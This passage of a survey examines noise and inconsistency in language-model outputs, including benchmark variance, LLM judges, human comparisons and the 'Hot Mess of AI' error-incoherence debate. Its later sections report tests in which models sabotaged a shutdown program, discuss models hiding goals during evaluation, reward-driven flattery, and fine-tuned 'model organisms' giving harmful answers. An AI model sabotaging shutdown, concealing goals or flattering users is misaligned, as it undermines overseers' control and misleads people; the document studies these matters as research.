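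The least demanding remedy is to divide the 10,000 items equally among several wordings, which requires no extra answers. With ten wordings, the main effect's contribution would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 and the total from 0.00012 to 0.00003, which would halve the standard error. To estimate each component separately, researchers would still need to test a smaller set of items with every wording.

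In the safety test, judges were a larger source of variation than wording. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Increasing to five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

Anand derives an equivalent limit for benchmarks with a single judge. If σ²ₛ is the variance from real differences between AI systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed

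σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

The number of items does not appear in the formula. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that Anand scored with a 0–5 rubric, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judge models and 0.80 for the six newest.

A developer can also exploit an influence that never averages out, such as prompt wording. If the invented model's developers tried 27 wordings on a very large test and published only the best score, they could expect to gain about 2 points. Twenty-seven is a realistic number, since Meta privately tested that many variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. Messing estimated the gain from this tactic in Elo points, a rating scale from chess.

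| Source of the verdicts | Expected gain with a median of 163 votes per model | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three LLM judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

More votes remove most of the gain under human voting, but only about a quarter of it with one judge and one prompt wording, because the developer can keep looking for a variant that suits that combination.

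### Sources a crossed experiment cannot separate

A crossed experiment can estimate only the effects of conditions that the researchers varied. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on measures such as sentiment and integrity. On average, differences between transcripts accounted for 34.4 percent of the variance and differences between models for 33.4 percent. The remaining 32.2 percent came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. The breakdown has no share for prompt wording because every model received the same prompt for each measure. The shares also depended heavily on the measure, with the transcripts' share ranging from 74 percent for sentiment to 4 percent for the proportion of specific words, such as names and dates.

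The results also depend on which wordings the researchers include. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the program cut off many of the answers. Messing reasonably excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share of variation due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent. An analysis of the other four prompts could not have predicted that effect.

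A handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate of the variance due to wording, even when the estimate is applied only to similar wordings. In Kishore's artificial data, the variance of the main effect of wording, estimated from four wordings, is 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts check beforehand that they are equivalent.

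Bias shared by every model and prompt wording does not add to the differences between them. Kishore built such a bias into the artificial data by making all the models reward longer responses, and neither the variance breakdown nor the measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. A variance breakdown therefore cannot measure a model's error-incoherence, the share of its total error that comes from variance.

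Noise in the training data is harder to isolate because every run and wording uses the same trained weights. The effect of contradictory documents appears as rerun noise or as an interaction between item and wording, and the experiment cannot trace it to them. Comparing models does not help much either. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that their "model" component combines training data with architecture, later training, default settings and the provider's software.

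To measure how much of the variation comes from noisy training data, researchers would have to extend the crossed experiment to models trained on cleaner and noisier versions of the same data, with several random seeds for each version. With only one model per version, they could not distinguish ordinary variation between seeds from an effect of the data.

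## Noise when models act as judges

A judgment is a verdict on a case about which competent people may differ. Sentencing a burglar, marking an essay and choosing the better of two chatbot answers all require judgment, while multiplying 17 by 24 does not. Such cases often have no known correct answer, but a noise audit does not need one. Language models are easy to audit because a model starts afresh each time it judges a case, whereas a human judge who heard the same case 20 times would remember the earlier verdicts.

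### The Supreme Court audit

Ng and colleagues chose 40 majority decisions from JUSTICE, a data set of 3,304 US Supreme Court cases from 1955 to 2021. The decisions covered nine areas of law, and each had at least 2,500 characters of facts. The researchers edited three of them to remove sentences that might have given away the outcome. They prompted the model to act as a Supreme Court justice and gave it the year, the names of the parties and the facts. The model had to write TRUE if it ruled for the first party and FALSE otherwise, and then give its reasons. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek's chat model each judged every case 20 times.

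The consistency score for a case is the share of its 20 verdicts that match the most common one. It runs from 0.5, for an even split, to 1, when all 20 agree. Llama averaged 1.00 and DeepSeek 0.985, so 12 of DeepSeek's 800 verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the case.

Neither model was accurate in the one run that Ng and colleagues scored. Llama matched the court's decision in 47.5 percent of the 40 cases and DeepSeek in 45 percent. The first party won 28 cases, so always ruling for the first party would have scored 70 percent. Both models fall short of that even with the margin of error, which is about 15 points for 40 cases. Siding with the first party too often cannot explain all the errors, because only 12 cases had another outcome. At least 9 of Llama's 21 errors and 10 of DeepSeek's 22 were rulings against a first party that had won.

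The audit is good evidence that these two models had little occasion noise with this prompt, but it cannot show that their judgments were free of noise. Ng and colleagues used only one wording, and a different one might have reversed some verdicts that would then have been just as repeatable. They had two judges but did not report how often the two agreed, so level and pattern noise remain unknown. They also did not report the temperature, so it is hard to say how surprising the consistency is.

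The task left little room for variation. The models read a short summary, without the briefs and records that might give a justice more to consider, and chose between two verdicts. If a model's support for the first party ranged from 60 to 95 percent across wordings, its most probable verdict would always be TRUE. In a task that asked for a prison term, the same variation could change the number of years.

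In a brief survey of the written reasons, Ng and colleagues noticed that they varied from run to run, although the verdicts stayed the same. The order of the answer may explain this. TRUE or FALSE came first, so the verdict depended on that one choice, and random choices in the explanation came too late to affect it. A losing party would still have received different explanations for its loss on different runs.

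### When the reasoning comes first

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, had models reason before giving a verdict, and found much less stability. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge on the panel dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and renamed the parties. Three other models then analysed each case step by step and answered a follow-up question about who should win. The researchers repeated this 20 times per case at a temperature of zero, with a fixed seed for GPT-4o.

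| Model | Cases with at least one differing verdict | Verdicts matching the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the cases. Its temperature was fixed at 1, and it gave differing verdicts on 14 of them.

The two legal studies' results differ partly because the studies measure consistency differently. If a model has a 5 percent chance of giving the rarer verdict on each run, its expected consistency is about 0.95, but it has a 64 percent chance of giving at least one differing verdict in 20 runs. DeepSeek's 12 unusual verdicts in the Supreme Court audit could have come from anywhere from 2 to 12 cases. By Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's measure, DeepSeek was therefore unstable on between 5 and 30 percent of cases, a range that includes Claude's result. GPT-4o and Gemini were clearly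 less stable.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to the harder cases, since the summaries had to present both sides equally strongly. The step-by-step analysis is another likely cause, because a rounding difference early in a long text can lead to a different argument and then a different verdict. A legal expert compared pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found that the analysis was sound in all of them, but that they weighed the same considerations differently. Researchers could test the effect of the step-by-step analysis by giving one model the same cases and asking for the verdict before the analysis in half of the runs and after it in the other half.

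Most of the instability was specific to each model, so an inconsistent verdict is only a weak sign that the law is unclear. The models still overlapped more than they would have by chance. All three were unstable on 24 of the same cases, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini worse. They calculated margins of error of about 1 point as if the 10,000 answers from each model were independent, but those answers cover only 500 cases. With a more realistic margin of about 4 points, all three results would be compatible with chance. The low accuracy is unsurprising because the human judges had also disagreed.

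### Choosing between similar answers

Many LLM judges rate the output of other models, often by choosing the better of two answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. Most pairs were much more stable, with a median of 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge exceeded 20 percent on 8 of the 29 pairs.

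Yagubyan calls the share of verdicts that go against the majority the flip rate and concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The real figure is probably higher, because either the first verdict or the rerun can differ from the majority. If 14 percent of verdicts on a pair go against the majority, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24 percent of the time.

Repeating the question and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more stable. On average, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90 percent, and 11 runs to 95 percent. Close calls need more runs because voting helps less when the judge's preference is weak. On the 15 least stable pairs, the vote needed 15 runs to reach 90 percent, and 50 runs were not enough for 95. By the binomial formula, if a judge favours one answer 70 percent of the time,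 a vote of 11 independent runs selects that answer 92 percent of the time, but only 63 percent of the time if the preference is 55 percent. The vote recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers, so the runs were not exact repeats. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly predictable, but its choice of answer would appear random. On 24 of the 29 pairs, both judges showed a significant preference for one position. At a temperature of zero, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the computation, but the shuffled order could also have caused it. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

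The answers in each pair were also deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Choosing inconsistently between two nearly equal answers does little harm, unless someone treats a single choice as proof that one model is better.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) kept the prompt and settings fixed, so differences between runs came only from sampling and computation. Three open-weight models each judged the same material three times. In one test they decided whether a summary was faithful to its source, and in another they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. The table shows how closely each model's runs agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

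| Judge | Faithful summaries | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations. Researchers often require an alpha of at least 0.8, but alpha can be low even when raw agreement is high. If 95 percent of labels are "faithful", two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be worse than chance. Alpha is therefore hard to compare with the consistency scores from the Supreme Court audit, although both studies used a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

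On the summaries, a majority vote over the three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling lowers accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Without sampling, the judges were about as accurate as in a typical single run, but they lost the accuracy gained by voting.

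A model's verdicts can contradict each other even when each question is asked only once. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and judges that score one answer higher than another but choose the lower-scored one when comparing the two directly.

### Order, labels and scales

*LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (Padolsey, 2025), an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, focuses on changes in how a question is presented. Across eight models, judges chose the second of two responses about 61 percent of the time. Changing the labels, such as from "Response A" to "(A)", could shift this by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. With one set of labels, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second response by more than 5 points. The same text received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from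 1 to 5, and 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

Despite the essay's title, most of these results concern bias and sensitivity to wording, not whether a judge repeats its verdicts. A judge's preference for the second response adds noise if a program shuffles the order, but it biases the comparison if one company's answers always come second. Padolsey therefore recommends repeating judgments to address random variation, but warns that repetition does not correct a systematic preference.

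The style of the text under review can also change the verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal or colloquial features to the input and used greedy decoding for the judges that ran locally. Colloquial fillers changed 12 percent of a Llama judge's verdicts, while each type of noise changed about 2 percent of a GPT judge's. Newer or larger judges tended to be more robust.

### Disagreement between models

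A model that gives the same verdict every time may still disagree with other models. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured all three kinds of noise at once by having 12 models mark 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The standard deviations in the table are the square roots of the variances in the paper.

| Kind of noise | Source | Share of total variance | Standard deviation (points) |
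|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Judges' overall severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Pattern | Judges' reactions to particular essays | 14.3% | 59 |
| Occasion | Reruns | 7.8% | 43 |

Most of the remaining variance came from differences between the essays. By these figures, the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of 61 points, compared with 139 points for the difference between two models' marks for the same essay. Rerunning one model would therefore reveal less than half of the typical disagreement between models. The reruns used a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the variance between reruns fell by 38 to 100 percent, depending on the model, but severity hardly changed.

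Trained human markers typically show less level noise than this. On a set of English essays, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of the two human raters, although two raters allow only a rough comparison. According to slides from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, pattern noise is the largest of the three kinds in human judgment generally. But level noise was slightly larger than pattern noise in the essay audit, and the judges' overall severity was also the largest source of variance in Messing's safety test.

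Differences in severity between judges can change a study's conclusion. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three frontier models use the same scoring guide to rate how much AI could affect particular work tasks. Their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimated effect of AI on local labour markets was significantly negative with one model's scores and slightly positive with another's. In *RAudit* (2026), which tests how models respond to criticism of their reasoning, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge changed the verdict on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from "discerning" to "sycophantic", even though the responses being judged were identical.

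*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people differed much more than models did on legal questions, even when model families, settings and prompts varied. The contrast with the essays may partly reflect which people the models were compared with. Trained essay markers learn to apply a common standard, while people who decide what an ordinary word means in a legal text may each rely on their own usage.

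### How human judges compare

Sentencing by human judges is very noisy. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 written cases. For a given crime, the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. According to strategy+business, the insurance company whose underwriters differed by about 55 percent also had claims adjusters whose payouts for identical claims differed by a median of 43 percent.

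Judges in the sentencing study may have taken less care over short, invented cases than they would over real ones. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using a Polish exam for aspiring judges, whose results affected their careers. All 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant from a court file of more than 100 pages. Their sentences ranged from a small fine to a long prison term.

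These audits compare different people who each judged a case once. The equivalent for language models is disagreement between models, such as the 139-point figure for essays. Ng and colleagues' near-perfect consistency scores resemble a single judge who gives the same verdict every time, and several such judges could still disagree widely with one another. A fair comparison with a model's reruns would require people to judge the same case again after forgetting it. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the data sets they used contain no repeated judgments by the same person, so it is unknown whether Qwen3 was less consistent than a human rater.

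In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) compared people and models on the same tasks. In the main experiment, a seller set a reserve price (the lowest acceptable bid) in each of 60 auctions. Forty people took part, and the researchers ran each of three models 40 times, each time with a different participant's profile, including age, gender and field of study.

| Seller | Standard deviation of the reserve price | Average profit per auction |
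|---|---|---|
| People | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | 34.1 |

The models earned about as much as people did, but their prices varied far less. Repeating the whole experiment gave results that correlated above 0.99, and varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference. Showing a model the first 30 decisions of a real participant and asking it to continue in the same way roughly doubled the diversity of its prices, but they still varied less than people's.

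Some of the variation in human prices was a consistent response to the number of bidders rather than noise, even if economic theory does not recommend that response. People raised their prices steadily as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26 beyond four bidders. The design also favours low variation among the models, because 40 profiles given to one model are not 40 independent sellers.

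*Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University, adds that models often react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation. The auction gives this claim little support, because people responded more strongly than the models to additional bidders.

Some influences that make human verdicts vary may affect models less. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already completed. The experiment used an appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges. It did not affect GPT-4o, which applied precedent correctly, as law students had done in the same experiment. Repeated runs of one version of the case would not reveal an influence like this, because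 it makes verdicts differ between legally equivalent versions.

When models' judgments vary, they can vary in the same way as people's. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two GPT and two Llama 2 models for the probability of various events, five times each at a temperature of 1. As with people, the answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Larger models' answers varied less.

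To explain this pattern, they used a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory, a person with an underlying belief θ in an event imagines *N* situations, counts how often the event occurs and moves the result towards 0.5. A number β controls the strength of that adjustment. The variance of repeated answers is

*N* × θ(1 − θ) / (*N* + 2β)²

With *N* = 10 and β = 1, answers have a standard deviation of 0.13 if θ is 0.5 and 0.08 if θ is 0.9. The theory fits the models' answers, but this is weak evidence that models and people reach their answers in similar ways. Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, answers that average *m* cannot have a variance above *m*(1 − *m*). This limit falls from 0.25 at an average of 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9, which by itself makes a similar pattern more likely.

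### One model for every case

If every court or school used the same model with the same prompt, differences between judges would disappear, but any mistake the model made consistently would affect everyone. Suppose 1,000 burglars each deserve 5 years in prison. Half of the human judges give 3 years and half give 7, while a model always gives 6. The mean squared error is 4 for the judges and 1 for the model, so the model is more accurate by that measure. But the human sentences add up to the correct total of 5,000 years, while the model's add up to 6,000. A burglar given 7 years by a human judge might also get a shorter sentence from another judge on appeal, whereas running the same model again would produce 6 years.

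Such errors can be one-sided. In the essay audit, with a pass mark of 600 and the human marks taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite would have wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. Averaging its repeated marks would not have helped, because they were consistently too low. When the researcher used 100 essays with human marks to correct Nova Lite's average severity, wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent, but wrongful passes rose to 16 percent. A shared bias is easier to correct than the separate biases of many judges, provided that reliable marks are available for comparison, but the correction does not remove the model's errors specific to particular essays.

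A model update can also change the marking standard for all pupils at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would see marks drop suddenly even if its pupils wrote as well as before. Re-marking 20 essays with both versions would detect most shifts of the sizes found in the audit.

Using several models instead of one restores some of the protection that a group of human judges provides. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman expects that averaging 12 underwriters' assessments would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. Averaging works only to the extent that the assessors make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, Kohli tested nine frontier models from seven families on whether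 one sentence follows from another, using items that each had 100 human answers. The models tended to make the same errors, so the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

For *n* judges whose errors all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard formula for the number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

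## Whether model errors are mostly bias or mostly variance

A majority vote over several runs helps when a model's errors are mostly variance, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. The difference matters more when models act without supervision. If an agent that handles a company's payments sometimes loses track of its task, the company can add second checks, spending limits and human approval for large transfers, as it would for an unreliable clerk. If the agent consistently pursues an unintended goal, a second copy of the same model may approve a transfer that serves that goal, and the developers have to find and correct the fault in its training.

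Much of the writing on AI risk is about an AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal. In the standard example, a company tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments to do so. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, pointed out that this fear assumes a "supercoherent" machine, although humans are intelligent and often behave like "a hot mess". The evidence that intelligence and coherence might diverge was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the rankings reflect only the opinions of eleven people.

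### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this in language models. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, and the work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The share of error due to variance is 0 if a model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its average answer is right and all its errors come from variation around that average. Both courts were 2 years too harsh on average, but Court A's variance was 0.5 out of a total error of 4.5, a share of 0.11, while Court B's was 8 out of 12, or 0.67. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the total errors.

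The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On MMLU and GPQA, it answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effects of both changing the examples and sampling.

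### Reasoning length and model size

On every task, the commercial models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took them more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation for why errors are more erratic when models reason for longer. A long argument can justify more of a question's answer options than a short one, which may justify only one or two. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. Another of the study's results counts against the idea that long reasoning makes errors erratic. Raising the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA slightly reduced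 error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer is therefore a warning sign that another run might end differently, but its length may not be the cause.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest group, though the increase was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar increase on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

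In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models got closer to the target, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

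### How a rarely wrong model can score 1

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that the measure itself could produce the trend with model size. The table applies the measure to four invented sets of 30 answers to one multiple-choice question. The last column uses a second version, based on the Brier score, which Hägele and colleagues also report.

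| Answers | Share that differ from the most common answer | Error-incoherence, main version | Error-incoherence, Brier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 right, 3 on one wrong option | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 right, 15 on one wrong option, 5 on another | 50% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 3 right, 27 on one wrong option | 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 30 on the same wrong option | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The models in the first and third rows are equally consistent, but one scores 1.00 and the other 0.11. A model that was right 29 times out of 30 would also score about 1.

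This happens because of how the main version calculates the average answer. It treats each answer as a set of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen option and 10⁻¹² instead of 0 for the others, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It then takes the geometric mean for each option by multiplying the 30 probabilities and taking the 30th root. In the first row, the right option has 27 ones and three values of 10⁻¹², so its mean is 10^(−12 × 3/30), or about 0.06. The wrong option has three ones and 27 values of 10⁻¹², so its mean is 10^(−12 × 27/30), or about 0.00000000002. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the right option has a probability of almost 1. The average answer is therefore right, so the bias is almost zero and the three errors all count as variance.

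The same thing happens whenever the right answer is the most common one. When a wrong answer is the most common, Graham and colleagues show that

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the right answer)

For the second row, this is (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.75.

The Brier version uses an ordinary average, which preserves the 90–10 split, but it still depends on accuracy. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option, its total error is 2(1 − *p*) and its squared bias is 2(1 − *p*)². Variance therefore makes up a share *p* of the total error, so error-incoherence on such a question equals the model's accuracy.

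If a model is right 27 times out of 30, a majority vote would remove practically all of its errors, so a score of 1 is correct. But the score does not measure how erratic the model is.

The split between bias and variance matters when comparing small and large models. Suppose each model answers ten questions 30 times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and is right 24 times out of 30 on each of the other five. The large model is right 29 times out of 30 on each of the ten.

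| | Wrong answers (of 300) | Answers that differ from the most common one | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 180 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Large model | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The large model departs from its usual answer a third as often as the small model, but its error-incoherence is six times as high because it no longer makes the consistent errors that kept the small model's error-incoherence low.

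Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. Larger models in these families therefore contradict themselves less, even where variance makes up more of their remaining error.

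The finding about reasoning length holds up better. When longer and shorter responses to the same question were compared, accuracy was about equal, so the total error in the score's denominator was too. With single-letter answers, the score could then rise only if the longer responses departed more often from the most common answer. Across questions, models were less accurate where they reasoned longer, which would tend to lower the score, but the score rose.

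### Rare errors that repeat

A model that is almost always right can still make consistent errors on a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, created about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models, took a majority vote over several answers to each version, and recorded where the vote was wrong. In the clearest case for each model, a single value in the problem accounted for 81 to 86 percent of the failures.

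In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and a given fraction of the golf balls are blue. The model must work out how many golf balls are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on low reasoning effort, repeatedly failed when the fraction was 2/7 but rarely failed with other fractions. In one answer it correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

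Counting only failed votes favours consistent errors, since voting removes most of the random ones. But the result shows that whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on which cases are treated as equivalent. Someone who treats all versions of the problem as interchangeable would see occasional failures with no apparent cause, which look like variance, but would see bias after rerunning the version with 2/7.

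### What the share of error can say about safety

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They stress that such accidents can still do serious harm.

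RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, but it would nearly always achieve its goal. RobertM also argues that the small models in the artificial experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal, so their bias is a poor model of misaligned intentions.

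Two of the paper's authors replied. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a sloppy blog post about the study but defended the paper, arguing that if a powerful model's few errors were mostly variance, the bad behaviour would at least be unlikely to serve the same goal across copies of the model and over time. Sohl-Dickstein also said that the measure does not cover how consistent a model is when it succeeds, conceding part of the point that Graham and colleagues made in their paper months later.

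The two sides also disagree about models that hide their own goals during testing. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. RobertM replies that the model could look friendly while it was being measured. Both are right. The definition would classify the behaviour correctly, but only in a test where the behaviour occurred, which limits what the study can show.

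A related gap concerns goals that developers train into a model by accident. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model's average departure from its training objective, and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They expect little of the second part in their own tasks, which have answer keys and unit tests. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that the second part would come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. For example, a customer-service model that developers reward for high satisfaction scores might learn to flatter customers, and it would get better at flattery as it became more capable. The study is therefore a reason to worry more about badly chosen training objectives, as Hägele and colleagues also recommend.

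### Ambiguity and indifference

Even a perfectly coherent agent can give different answers to the same question. Graham and colleagues name two reasons, ambiguity and indifference.

One example of ambiguity comes from tests in which models were told to let themselves be shut down and then worked through a series of problems. The models often sabotaged the shutdown program, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers later found that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models had probably interpreted the unclear instruction differently from run to run.

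To illustrate indifference, they use studies that force models to choose which country's citizens to save. A model with no preference still has to name a country, and small cues may decide which one. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Indifference may also explain a striking example in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a question about being disconnected on which Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B in almost every run. The question allowed only those two answers, and the researchers picked it because its variance was among the highest in the data.

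Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes as far as possible by writing 175 short questions that either have a clear answer or involve high stakes. In one, a user who has had four beers and feels fine asks whether it is all right to drive home. The models answered in their own words, so a model that found a question unclear could say so every time and count as consistent. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped them so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

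They express the result as an effective number of positions per question. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy of a question is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

and the effective number of positions is *e* raised to the average *H*. It is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if every question splits them evenly between two positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. A model would get this score if 19 answers out of 20 agreed on three questions in ten and all 20 agreed on the rest.

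A smaller test added irrelevant cues, such as a threat or the promise of a tip, to 20 factual questions. All 16 models gave the same position in all 60 answers to at least 17 of the questions. In the models that varied noticeably, most of the variation was between answers to the same version of a question rather than between versions.

The low scores do not prove that these models are coherent in general, because the researchers chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers train commercial models on many of the same topics. The scores are also compatible with the finding that variance makes up much of a model's error, since variance can cause most of a model's few errors even if the model varies very little. The test doesn't measure bias, so a model that told the drinker to drive home 20 times out of 20 would get a perfect score.

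### Narrow fine-tuning and self-contradiction

Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of material showed large contradictions on the same questions. Researchers use some of these models as "model organisms", which have a deliberately induced fault and stand in for dangerous future systems. A well-known one was fine-tuned on insecure code and then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics.

This model's answers to each question spanned about 2.4 effective positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while GPT-4.1, the model it was made from, gave one. Answers from another model, trained on biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's, often identified it as the chancellor of Germany. That model was equally likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?", which suggests a strong association with the topic more than a stable false identity.

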